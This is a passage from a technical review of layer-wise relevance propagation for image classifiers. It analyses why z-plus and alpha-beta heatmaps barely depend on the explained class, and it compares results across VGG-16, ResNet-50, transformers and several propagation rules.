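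In VGG-16, relevance probably spreads across the picture mostly in the fully connected layers. Each neuron in the lowest of these layers has 25,088 inputs, from 512 channels at each of 7 by 7 locations. If its positive contributions come from all over the picture, a single propagation step spreads its relevance widely. This would explain why Gu and colleagues found almost identical maps for eight neurons in that layer. The two fully connected layers above it average over thousands of such neurons, which should make the maps for different classes even more alike. Only differences in local detail would then remain for the convolutional layers to remove.

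When the fully connected layers use LRP-z and only the convolutional layers use z-plus, the convolutional part supplies a fixed picture, and the upper layers can only make regions of it brighter or darker (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*). If the last convolutional output has 8 by 8 locations, the choice of class can change the brightness on an 8-by-8 grid. Sixt and Landgraf also note that Montavon, Samek and Müller advised against too many fully connected layers in 2018, because relevance could lose its connection to the predicted concept on its way back. This advice agrees with the theorem, which came two years later.

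### Tests of the rank-1 explanation

If dropping negative terms causes the convergence, removing them from a method that doesn't converge should make it converge. Sixt and colleagues tried this with DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each flow into the other through negative weights. They removed these crossings, so that positive relevance could pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This leaves two separate chains of matrices, one non-negative and one non-positive. The product of any two matrices in the non-positive chain is non-negative, so that chain should converge too. The altered method converged, as they had predicted. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation because they changed only the suspected cause.

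Arras, Osman and Samek suggested in 2022 that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers. They had found that alpha1-beta0 maps located the right objects in CLEVR, a dataset of artificial scenes paired with questions such as how many cubes a scene contains. Sixt and Landgraf replicated the set-up with a relation network, which compares pairs of locations in the picture, and reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%. They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type and with maps for a different question about the same scene.

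Changing the answer did not visibly change the map, but changing the question moved the highlights to other objects. Most pixels differed little in either case, but ten times as many changed by nearly the full brightness range when the question changed as when only the answer did. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this difference to the architecture. The network attaches a coded version of the question to each of the 4,096 pairs of locations before processing them, so a new question changes the activations and therefore the matrices of the backward pass, while a new answer changes only the vector that pass starts from.

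The experiment shows that a heatmap can highlight the object a question is about without depending on which answer the user wants explained. It is a good reply to the suggestion about very deep networks. But it can't distinguish the rank-1 explanation from the mask explanation, because changing the question also changes which ReLUs are active.

The z-plus rule has this problem even though it can be derived from Deep Taylor Decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points of the decomposition stay constant for small changes in the layers' inputs, the result is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. With a root at zero, this is essentially gradient times input, which responds to the class. If the root points vary with the input, as they do for z-plus, a suitable choice of them can justify any heatmap. The theory therefore permits both class-sensitive and class-insensitive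 rules, and the non-negative matrices result from the choice of root points, which it leaves to the user.

### Alignment with the input

The rank-1 theorem implies that the heatmaps share a pattern, but it doesn't describe that pattern. Zheng and colleagues propose that it resembles the input image. They call this resemblance input alignment and measure it by the cosine between the heatmap and the image.

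The idea goes back to Nie and colleagues, who analysed Guided Backprop in a network with one convolutional layer and random Gaussian weights. They proved that with enough filters the map approximates the input image, whichever class the user explains, while the gradient approximates random noise. For 3-by-3-pixel colour filters, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their analysis, adding more random layers hardly changes the result.

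A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let the input $x$ point to the right, and let eight neurons have weight vectors of equal length spread evenly around a circle, starting at 22.5° from $x$. The ReLU sets the outputs of the four neurons whose weights point left to zero. The weights of the other four point at 22.5° and 67.5° above and below $x$. A backward pass adds up these four vectors with coefficients from the layer above. If all the coefficients are 1, the upward and downward parts cancel and the sum points along $x$. If the coefficients are +1 for the upper two and −1 for the lower two, the sum is perpendicular to $x$ and no longer resembles the input. Discarding the two negative terms leaves a sum at 45° to $x$. With thousands of neurons, the vectors that remain usually lie on all sides of $x$, so their sum points close to the direction of $x$.

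The class affects the heatmap only through the coefficients. The coefficients for "zebra" and "elephant" keep different subsets of the active neurons, but in a large random network almost any large subset sums to a vector in roughly the same direction.

Zheng and colleagues generalize this to negative filtering rules. Such a rule takes the gradient's backward step and sets some terms to zero so that the result has a larger inner product with the activations of the layer below. They prove that Guided Backprop, z-plus and RectGrad, which keeps only the strongest contributions, all qualify. They then extend the result of Nie and colleagues from Gaussian weights to any independent weights without a preferred direction. They also prove that if the relevance arriving at a hidden layer is proportional to that layer's activations, the map below aligns with the input at least as well as it would with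 random relevance. This last result requires the neurons' weight vectors to have equal length and be at right angles to each other.

They checked these results on VGG-16 by starting with the gradient and replacing its rule with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top. The more layers they replaced, the more the result aligned with the input. They also tested weights drawn from three distributions. A ring-shaped distribution, which has no preferred direction, did about as well as a Gaussian one, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. This supports their emphasis on direction rather than the Gaussian shape.

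Alignment was much weaker with trained weights than with random ones. Trained VGG-16 met the conditions on length and right angles poorly, and the maps lost colour and background detail, such as the branches around a bird. If two heatmaps each have a cosine of 0.9 with the image, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.62. Two classes' maps can therefore differ considerably when alignment is imperfect, but the maps on trained VGG-16 were almost identical.

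Zheng and colleagues also make a doubtful simplification to z-plus by dropping its normalization, arguing that rescaling the finished map makes it irrelevant. But the normalization divides by each neuron's own total of positive contributions, and these totals differ between neurons, so a single rescaling of the whole map cannot replace the separate divisions. The theorem about random networks may still describe z-plus well, but it applies more directly to Guided Backprop.

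### Alignment against the rank-1 explanation

Zheng and colleagues make two arguments for preferring their account. The better one is that the rank-1 theorem doesn't cover Guided Backprop and RectGrad, whose maps look like those of z-plus and change as little when the weights are randomized. The theorem doesn't apply because the backward passes of these methods are not products of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't cover these methods, but they treat the failure of Guided Backprop as a different one and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

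The other argument rests on the experiment in which deleting most of the upper layers' weights damaged VGG-16's heatmaps far more than randomizing the weights did. Zheng and colleagues argue that under the rank-1 account, no change to the upper layers' weights could affect the map, while under their own account, only changes that disrupt the alignment would.

That prediction would follow only if the untouched lower layers formed an exact rank-1 product. In VGG-16 those layers are convolutional and mix relevance only locally, so a drastic change in the relevance arriving from above should still be visible below. The deletion experiment rules out an exact rank-1 product, as the success of contrastive maps already had, but it is not evidence against the weaker claim that each z-plus layer shrinks the difference between classes.

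The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when only the class changes:

| | Masks and switches | Rank-1 product | Input alignment | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or LRP-z | Alike | Can differ | Can differ | Values differ |
| Guided Backprop | Alike | Not covered | Alike | Almost alike |
| z-plus, trained VGG-16 | Same non-zero pixels | Nearly proportional | Both resemble the image | Almost identical |
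| Difference between two z-plus maps | No clear prediction | Small, shrinking with depth | Small where alignment is strong | Small but informative |

The mask explanation fails on the first row. The other two explanations are compatible, since the single direction the matrices converge to could itself be an image aligned with the input. For z-plus on a trained network, the rank-1 explanation fits the evidence better, because it accounts for maps that are nearly proportional to each other even where they no longer match the image well. Alignment helps explain why the shared map looks like the outlines of the objects in the photograph, and it also applies to rules the theorem doesn't cover.

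Zheng and colleagues varied the network's weights but not the explained class, so they did not directly test whether their account explains class-insensitivity. One could test this by comparing the z-plus maps of two classes on VGG-16, first with random weights and then with trained weights. If alignment makes the maps alike, they should differ more in the trained network, where alignment is weaker.

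## Which rules and which networks show the effect

If a product of non-negative matrices makes the heatmaps alike, the effect should be strongest under z-plus, weaker under rules that give negative contributions more weight, and absent under LRP-z. The effect should also depend on the network, because some architectures mix relevance across the whole image sooner than others. Sixt and colleagues tested both predictions on three networks by measuring cosine similarity convergence (CSC).

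### Computing CSC

CSC replaces the starting vector of a class with random numbers. For one image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the forward pass, which fixes the matrices of the backward pass.
2. Choose a layer, normally the last, and draw two random relevance vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ for it, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
3. Propagate both vectors down through the network with the rule under test.
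4. At each layer on the way, compute the cosine of the angle between the two results $a$ and $b$:

$$s_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a^T b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The backward pass is linear, so a random vector over the output neurons produces a random mixture of all the classes' heatmaps. If those heatmaps share one pattern, every mixture has that pattern, and the cosine is randomly 1 or −1 because a mixture can come out negative. Sixt and colleagues report medians close to 1, so they presumably ignored the sign.

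Sixt and colleagues also considered a more direct measurement, building the product of the matrices and comparing its two largest singular values, but decided against it because the product is so large. Random vectors take much less computation and are unlikely to miss a direction in which the product fails to converge. For each network, they used 200 validation images with five random draws per image, which gave 1,000 convergence paths.

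Two vectors of equal length differ by 14% of that length when their cosine is 0.99, and by 0.14% when it is $1 - 10^{-6}$.

### Convergence by rule

Alpha1-beta0 was among the fastest methods to converge. It converged even on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. This network has only four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, but the median cosine at the lowest layer was above $1 - 10^{-6}$. This is further evidence that the problem is not limited to very deep networks. The fully connected layers may account for much of the speed. The lower one has 8,192 inputs and 1,024 neurons, so a single z-plus step already averages over many neurons.

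Alpha2-beta1, the usual choice for showing negative evidence, also converged. All the methods except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In the random-logit test, the converging methods as a group gave almost identical heatmaps for the true class and a random one, so a little negative relevance is evidently not enough to distinguish the classes.

Sixt and colleagues chose their third setting, alpha5-beta4, after simulating chains of random matrices whose negative entries were weighted by β. The chains still converged when β was below about 4. On VGG-16, alpha5-beta4 converged less than the other settings, but on ResNet-50 it converged considerably. They do not explain why. The skip connections in ResNet-50 pass some relevance straight down, which should slow convergence, but the network also has many more layers.

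The heatmaps from alpha5-beta4 were noisier as well. A bound from Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, helps to explain why. Starting from one unit of relevance, the positive relevance $t$ layers further down adds up to at most

$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$$

when β is above zero. The bound grows by a factor of 4 per layer for alpha2-beta1 and by a factor of 10 for alpha5-beta4. Under z-plus, the total stays at 1. Real heatmaps need not come near these limits, but any such growth leads to large values that nearly cancel, as in the example with two groups of neurons.

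LRP-z did not converge on any of the three networks. This agrees with the random-logit test, where LRP-z maps changed with the class. Among rules applied uniformly to every layer, the ones that avoid convergence are also the ones with noisy maps.

### One location at a time

In a convolutional layer, Sixt and colleagues computed a separate cosine for each location in the grid. The cosine compares how two vectors divide relevance among the channels at one location, and is unaffected by how much relevance the location has. The following invented layer has two locations with two channels each:

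| | Left, channel 1 | Left, channel 2 | Right, channel 1 | Right, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

For both classes, the relevance on the left splits 3 to 1 and the relevance on the right splits equally. The cosine between the classes is therefore 1 at each location, which is complete convergence under CSC. But "zebra" has 80% of its relevance on the left and "elephant" has 80% on the right, so their heatmaps would highlight different halves of the picture. A single cosine over all four numbers would be 0.47.

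CSC therefore shows whether the class can still change the local detail of a heatmap, but not whether it can make one region brighter than another. The random-logit test also detects changes in regional brightness, because it compares whole maps. For alpha1-beta0 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the test gave a high SSIM, so regional brightness hardly changed either. For the CIFAR-10 network, the CSC result alone doesn't show whether the class affects regional brightness.

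The cosines also jump at the input, where each location has only three colour channels. Vectors with three entries are more likely to be similar by chance than the 64-entry vectors at the first convolutional layer, so the values at that layer are a better guide.

### Composite LRP

Composite LRP is meant to combine the class-sensitivity of LRP-z with the smoothness of the alpha-beta rule. It applies LRP-z, or a version with a very small constant in the denominator, to the fully connected layers near the output. It uses alpha1-beta0 or alpha2-beta1 for the convolutional layers, and often the flat rule for the input layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe composite LRP as a practice that had spread among users without anyone measuring its benefits.

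One reason for this division is that LRP-z becomes noisy only after many layers, so it is safe to use in the few at the top. Another is that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, and a logit can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also varied how many layers used the flat rule, starting from the input. Applying it to the first three convolutional layers gave coarser maps than applying it at the input alone, and applying it to the whole convolutional stack showed little more than each animal's rough location. From these maps, they concluded that the alpha-beta rule fails to pick out the object when applied in the upper layers but is useful in the lower ones.

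To measure the benefit, they calculated the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the bounding box of the target object. They then divided it by the box's share of the image area:

$$\mu_w = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

$R$ is positive relevance and $S$ is area in pixels. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1, and a score of 2 means relevance is twice as dense in the box as in the whole image. The division gives small objects more influence on the average.

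The test assumes that the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object's bounding box or everything outside it. Covering the box reduced the class logit more than covering the rest of the image, especially for small objects.

They used two collections and a different network for each. For PASCAL VOC 2007, CaffeNet, a relatively shallow network, provided maps for every class present in about 10,000 images, or some 15,000 maps per method. For ImageNet, VGG-16 provided one map for each of the 50,000 validation images. These are the average scores:

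| | VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| alpha2-beta1 | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| LRP-z | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| Composite with alpha1-beta0 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Composite with alpha1-beta0 and flat rule | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| Composite with alpha2-beta1 | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Composite with alpha2-beta1 and flat rule | 2.716 | 1.902 |

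One version of the published table mistakenly labels two ImageNet rows as uniform alpha2-beta1, one with a score of 1.797 and the other with 1.702. The October 2019 version labels the 1.797 row as composite LRP, which is otherwise missing from the misprinted table, so 1.702 is the score for uniform alpha2-beta1.

### Why alpha1-beta0 and LRP-z change places

LRP-z scored well above alpha1-beta0 on VOC but well below it on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of classes in each image. VOC images often contain several classes, and the alpha-beta rule tends to mark all the objects, so much of its relevance falls outside the target's box. ImageNet images usually contain only one class, so this tendency has little effect on the rule's score.

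LRP-z has the opposite weakness, becoming noisier with depth. VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13 by the paper's count, which evidently includes pooling layers. The score counts only positive relevance, so a map with positive and negative values speckled across the image scores much like one with evenly spread relevance.

Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because it changed the images and the network together. Running VGG-16 on VOC would show whether alpha1-beta0 loses its advantage when several classes are present. Running CaffeNet on ImageNet would show how much of LRP-z's decline comes from depth.

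The advantage of composite LRP also differs between the collections. On VOC, even the worst composite (2.475) clearly beat the best uniform rule (2.128). On ImageNet, the two composites with alpha1-beta0 barely beat uniform alpha2-beta1 (1.704 to 1.702). The gap narrows further without the correction for size, with 71.4% of positive relevance inside the box for the best composite and 69.9% for uniform alpha1-beta0. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than the choice of α and β, but only the VOC results support this strongly.

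A high score does not prove that a map depends on the class. If a dog and a chair each occupy 20% of a picture, and a method gives both classes the same map with half the relevance on each object, it scores 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for both. Guided Backprop scored 1.943 on VOC, although other studies found that its maps hardly change with the class. The scores are better evidence when they agree with a direct comparison, as they do for composite LRP on VGG-16, whose maps separated the cat from the dog.

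### Composite LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues found a limit to this improvement. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, the composite maps changed only in the brightness of whole regions, and the fine structure inside each region stayed the same. The CSC values showed where this happened. Random vectors remained different through the fully connected layers, which used LRP-z, and began to align as soon as they reached the layers that used the alpha-beta rule.

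Composite LRP can therefore show whether the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat or the dog, but it can't reliably show which details of the cat matter. The fur pattern that Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw in their "tiger cat" map could be specific to that class, or the lower layers could highlight it on that cat whichever class is being explained.

On ResNet-50, composite LRP did not prevent the heatmaps for different classes from converging across the whole image. Below this network's only fully connected layer, a global average pooling layer replaces each channel's 7-by-7 grid with its mean, so the gradient of a class's logit is the same at all 49 cells in a channel. LRP-z multiplies the gradient by the activations, so the cells can still start with different amounts of relevance. But the layers immediately below use the alpha-beta rule, and their grids are only seven cells wide. Three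 successive 3-by-3 convolutions can carry relevance from the central cell to all the others, so a few of them act much like a fully connected layer and can remove the regional differences. VGG-16's convolutional layers work on grids of at least 14 by 14 cells, where relevance needs more steps to spread.

The evidence for ResNet-50 is less direct than for VGG-16 because Sixt and colleagues tested composite LRP with CSC and weight randomization but did not change the class. Binder, Weber and colleagues warned that skip connections preserve part of a ResNet's output when weights are randomized, so a stable heatmap is harder to interpret. This objection does not apply to CSC, which leaves the weights unchanged. A random-logit test of composite LRP on ResNet-50 would still be worthwhile.

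In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang and colleagues also let their search for better LRP settings choose different rules for different layers of VGG-16, but these composites did not consistently beat a single alpha-beta rule with tuned values. The researchers attribute this to the size of the search space and the amount of computation required. However, the search did not reward class-sensitivity, so a composite that separated classes better would not have scored higher for doing so.

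### The gamma rule

The gamma rule replaces the choice between LRP-z and z-plus with a sliding scale. It adds extra weight γ to the positive contributions and keeps the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left( z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+ \right)} R_j$$

With γ = 0 this is LRP-z. As γ grows, the extra terms dominate both the numerator and the denominator, and the rule approaches alpha1-beta0. For a neuron with contributions of 6, 3 and −3 and a relevance of 12, the shares are:

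| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (LRP-z) | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| γ = 1 | 9.6 | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| γ = 10 | 8.25 | 4.13 | −0.38 |
| γ = 100 | 8.03 | 4.01 | −0.04 |
| alpha1-beta0 (z-plus) | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The gamma rule can be written as an alpha-beta rule in which β varies between neurons. If a neuron's positive contributions total $P$ and its negative ones total $N$ in magnitude, then

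$$\beta_j = \frac{N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}$$

An active ReLU neuron without a bias has $P > N$, so its $\beta_j$ is always below $1/\gamma$. With γ ≥ 1, every such neuron sends out less negative relevance than under alpha2-beta1, which converges. We should therefore expect the gamma rule to be class-insensitive on ReLU networks if every layer uses it with γ ≥ 1. This prediction could be wrong, because a β that varies between neurons could behave differently from a fixed one.

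Users seldom apply the rule uniformly. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) describe the usual recommendation to use it in the lower layers, where smoothness matters most, and either the gamma rule or a small constant in the denominator in higher layers. This combination is another form of composite LRP, probably with the same restriction to coarse regions. They also remark that z-plus gives results similar to those of the alpha-beta and gamma rules, but they are describing the heatmaps in general, not their dependence on the class.

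Klotz and colleagues used such a mixture on ResNet-18, which, like ResNet-50, ends in global average pooling. Their LRP maps separated land-cover classes poorly, as we would expect from the analysis of ResNet-50, although legitimate overlap between the classes could also explain this.

### Beta and gamma on newer networks

Binder and colleagues compared values of β and γ on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S (a more recent convolutional network) and SwinV2-T (a small vision transformer) to see how quickly the average heatmap over altered copies of an image stabilises. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they made two sets of copies with random noise or colour changes, averaged the heatmaps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. They presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

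The table is from the supplement to the conference version and covers sets of 25 noisy copies, with maps in their original scale. Each number is the median distance for the squared gradient divided by the median distance for the LRP rule, so a higher number means the LRP rule was more stable.

| | z-plus (β = 0) | alpha2-beta1 (β = 1) | γ = 1,000 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 433.5 | 68.1 | 405.2 | 334.1 |
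| EfficientNetV2-S | 1,549.4 | 473.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| SwinV2-T | 10,757.4 | 1,469.6 | 925.6 | 641.7 |

On ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs, the gamma rule was about as stable as z-plus, as the limit of $1/\gamma$ on β suggests. It was less stable than z-plus on the other two networks, whose activation functions let some negative values through. A neuron in these networks can pass on relevance even if its negative contributions outweigh its positive ones, so the gamma rule's denominator can be close to zero even when γ is large. Lifted gamma, a self-tuning variant, restored the stability on EfficientNetV2-S, with ratios of 1,297 and 1,141 for the same two values of γ.

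However, the two versions of the paper report different results for EfficientNetV2-S. The September 2025 version reports ratios of 2,218 and 1,490 for the ordinary gamma rule, close to the 2,378 for z-plus. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is unsafe to assume that the gamma rule with γ = 100 or even γ = 1,000 behaves like z-plus outside ReLU networks.

In the same supplement, Binder and colleagues also tested the maps' faithfulness by covering the most relevant parts of the image first and measuring how the output fell. On all three networks, the maps did worse if β was too high or γ too low. For a picture of a tricycle on SwinV2-T, γ = 10 was too low and γ = 1,000 was suitable. The better settings by this measure are therefore closer to z-plus.

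Stability tests, and covering tests that track only one class, do not penalize a rule for producing heatmaps that barely change from class to class. Choosing β and γ by these tests alone therefore leads a user towards the settings with the most class-insensitive heatmaps.

Binder and colleagues suggest that their bounds explain why LRP maps change so little when the weights are randomized, since the bounds for the alpha-beta rule do not depend on the size of the weights. The bounds are compatible with class-insensitive maps but do not imply them, because they limit only the size of the relevance values. For example, a chain of identity matrices also keeps relevance within the bounds, and it preserves every difference between two classes.

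### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses attention layers that can pass information between any two of them. A rule that assigns only non-negative shares of relevance might therefore spread relevance over the whole image within a few layers, although the skip connections around each layer would counteract this. These arguments don't settle whether vision transformers show the effect, and most studies that have applied LRP to them had other aims.

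AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends LRP to attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) uses it as a baseline on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer family, and evaluates the maps with perturbation tests for the predicted class. These tests give no evidence about the maps for other classes.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) contains the closest example to a comparison of classes. It applies AttnLRP to ViT-B/16 on a picture of a dog and a cat. The logits were 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat", so both classes had strong support. But the heatmap is contrastive, meaning that it explains the difference between the two logits, so it doesn't show whether separate heatmaps for the two classes look alike. The example also covers only one image.

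*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) includes two baselines that use LRP's ordinary rules. One carries relevance back to the image, and the other stops at the attention map nearest the output. Comparing the heatmaps for two classes at both depths, over many images, would show how much of the difference between the heatmaps the lower layers remove. The random-logit test by Satkiewicz and colleagues included a vision transformer, but their way of averaging makes the scores hard to interpret.

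### Results by network and rule

In the following table, "untested" means that the studies discussed here neither compared maps for different classes nor measured CSC for that combination.

| Network | Rule | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 6 layers | alpha1-beta0 | CSC | Converges, median above $1 - 10^{-6}$ |
| AlexNet | z-plus | Side-by-side maps | Almost identical |
| CaffeNet | alpha1-beta0, LRP-z, composite | Localization on VOC | 1.486, 2.128 and up to 2.716; no direct comparison of maps |
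| GoogLeNet | z-plus | Side-by-side maps | Almost identical, but padding distorted some maps |
| VGG-16 | z-plus or alpha1-beta0 | Side-by-side maps, random-logit test, CSC | Almost identical |
| VGG-16 | alpha2-beta1 | CSC | Converges |
| VGG-16 | alpha5-beta4 | CSC | Converges less, noisy maps |
| VGG-16 | LRP-z | Random-logit test, CSC | Maps change with the class, but are noisy |
| VGG-16 | Composite | Side-by-side maps, CSC | Bright regions change, local detail hardly does |
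| VGG-16 | Gamma in every layer | None | Untested |
| ResNet-50 | alpha1-beta0 | Random-logit test, CSC | Almost identical |
| ResNet-50 | alpha2-beta1, alpha5-beta4 | CSC | Both converge |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-z | Random-logit test, CSC | Maps change with the class |
| ResNet-50 | Composite | CSC, randomized weights | Converges across the picture; no comparison of classes |
| ResNet-50 | Gamma | Stability, faithfulness | Untested |
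| ResNet-18 | Gamma, small constant and LRP-z by thirds | SSIM between classes on satellite images | Lowest or tied for lowest of five methods |
| EfficientNetV2-S, SwinV2-T | z-plus, alpha2-beta1, gamma | Stability, faithfulness | Untested |
| DeiT | AttnLRP | Perturbation tests for the predicted class | Untested |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | One map of a logit difference | Separate class maps untested |
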